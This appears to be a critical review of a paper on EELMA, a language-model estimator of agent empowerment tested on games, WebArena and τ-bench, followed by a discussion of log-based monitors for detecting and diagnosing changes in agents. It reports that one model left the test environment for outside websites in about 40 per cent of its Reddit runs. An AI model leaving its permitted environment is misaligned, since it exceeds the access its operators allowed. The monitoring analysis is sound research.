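The same web page or game position can be worded in many ways, so counting identical texts doesn't work. The paper's algorithm, EELMA, uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It then trains networks to pick out a given run's later observation from among observations taken from other runs. One score, $f(o,o_*)$, uses only the current observation, and another, $g(o,a,o_*)$, also uses the action. The estimate is the average of $g-f$, which measures how much knowing the action helps identify the later observation.

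Each score has its own lower bound on information, but the difference between two lower bounds isn't a bound. EELMA's estimate can therefore be too high or too low, and it is sometimes negative, which the true value can't be.

The paper first tested EELMA in two games, a small grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Its estimates for different states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with values obtained by counting. When another model rephrased the descriptions of the states, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits in the grid and 0.13 bits in the puzzle. Counting had errors of 0.30 and 0.44 bits because it treated each new wording as a new state.

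The paper then compared empowerment with reward in more realistic settings. In WebArena, a set of imitation websites, four models carried out tasks on four kinds of site. On three of them, models with more empowerment also earned more reward, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94, but the shopping site showed no clear relationship. In τ-bench, a test of customer service with software tools, empowerment and reward ranked three sizes of the same model in the same order on airline requests, but in opposite orders on retail requests.

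| Measure | Correlation with reward, WebArena | Correlation with reward, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (EELMA) | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Variety of states visited | 0.16 | −0.71 |
| Variety of actions | 0.09 | −0.54 |
| Share of visited states that were unique | −0.38 | 0.60 |

These figures pool all the sites and request types. Empowerment did better than the simpler measures, but there are only 16 combinations of model and site in WebArena and six of model and request type in τ-bench. With so few, neither 0.39 nor 0.71 is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

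The exceptions show that unhelpful actions can also raise the estimate. In the retail tests, smaller models made up many invalid commands and got back many different error messages, so their actions did affect what they saw next, but not in a useful way. On the imitation Reddit site, one model left the test environment for outside websites in about 40 per cent of its runs. It reached a wide range of pages and had a high estimate, but did poorly on its tasks.

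EELMA costs less than methods that need repeated trials. For WebArena, training it added about 5 per cent to the cost of collecting the runs. But the saving comes from using only the recorded runs, which in this case don't justify a causal interpretation.

The main problem is that EELMA's inputs don't include the agent's task, which influences the current action and all the later ones. Suppose half of the tasks on a shopping site are to find a printer and the other half are to find a camera. The agent moves its pointer over the matching menu item, which changes nothing, and clicks on it a few steps later. The pointer movement predicts the final page perfectly, so the measure gives it 1 bit. But the movement has no influence on that page. The task is a common cause of both, so the agent would still have gone to the same page if somebody had moved the pointer to the other item.

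The paper's argument for a link between empowerment and reward assumes that the agent picks its actions according to its goal, and that the distant future is related to the current action only through that goal. In that limit, all of the measured information comes from the goal, which is the common cause of the action and the future, so the measure doesn't capture what the action does. It can still be used as a sign of ability, since an agent whose actions reveal its goal and whose goal predicts where it ends up is probably competent.

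The close match with counting shows that EELMA can estimate the observational quantity well. It doesn't show whether that quantity is causal, because the counts came from the same kind of logs and also left out the goal. To test that, we would have to replace some of the agent's actions and see whether the later states change as predicted.

In one experiment, the agent had to find a username and password and log in to a shop's administration page. Entering a valid password had an average estimate of 0.15 bits, compared with −0.11 bits for an invalid one. The action very likely caused this difference, because a valid password opens pages that an invalid one doesn't. But we know that from how passwords work, and couldn't infer it from the estimates alone.

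Including the goal in the record would help. If the record contains everything the model reads before it acts, such as the task, the page and its notes from earlier steps, its action varies only through the random choice of words. That choice has no hidden connection to later events, provided the record also includes any reasoning the agent carries forward. But such a long text is unlikely to occur twice, so getting several actions from the same situation would usually mean restoring that situation and running the agent again.

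### Detecting a change and finding its cause

Detecting a change requires only a measure that is steady in normal operation and changes when something goes wrong. The measure doesn't have to be causal, or even give the correct number of bits. A monitor based on $P$ could be useful even if most of its baseline comes from sparse bins, as long as its false alarm rate is low enough and the bins stay the same.

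Working out what changed is harder. Hafez and colleagues suggest that a rise in forward uncertainty indicates a problem in the environment, while a rise in backward uncertainty indicates one in the agent. They leave automatic diagnosis for future work. But suppose the log contains the commands a robot sends to its motors. A worn motor that adds a random error to each command would produce the same log as a gusty wind that pushes the robot by the same random amounts. Forward uncertainty would rise in both cases, and no calculation on the log could identify the cause.

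An experiment can show whether the robot's errors come from its motor or its surroundings. The operator could bring the robot indoors, send it a fixed series of commands and see whether the errors continue. If they do, the motor is at fault. If a software agent's results have become erratic, restoring a saved state and repeating one action many times would show how much the results vary when the agent's choices stay the same.

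Such tests interrupt the agent's work, so it makes sense to run them only when needed. A monitor that uses only the record can stay on all the time, and its alarms can show the operator when a test is worthwhile.
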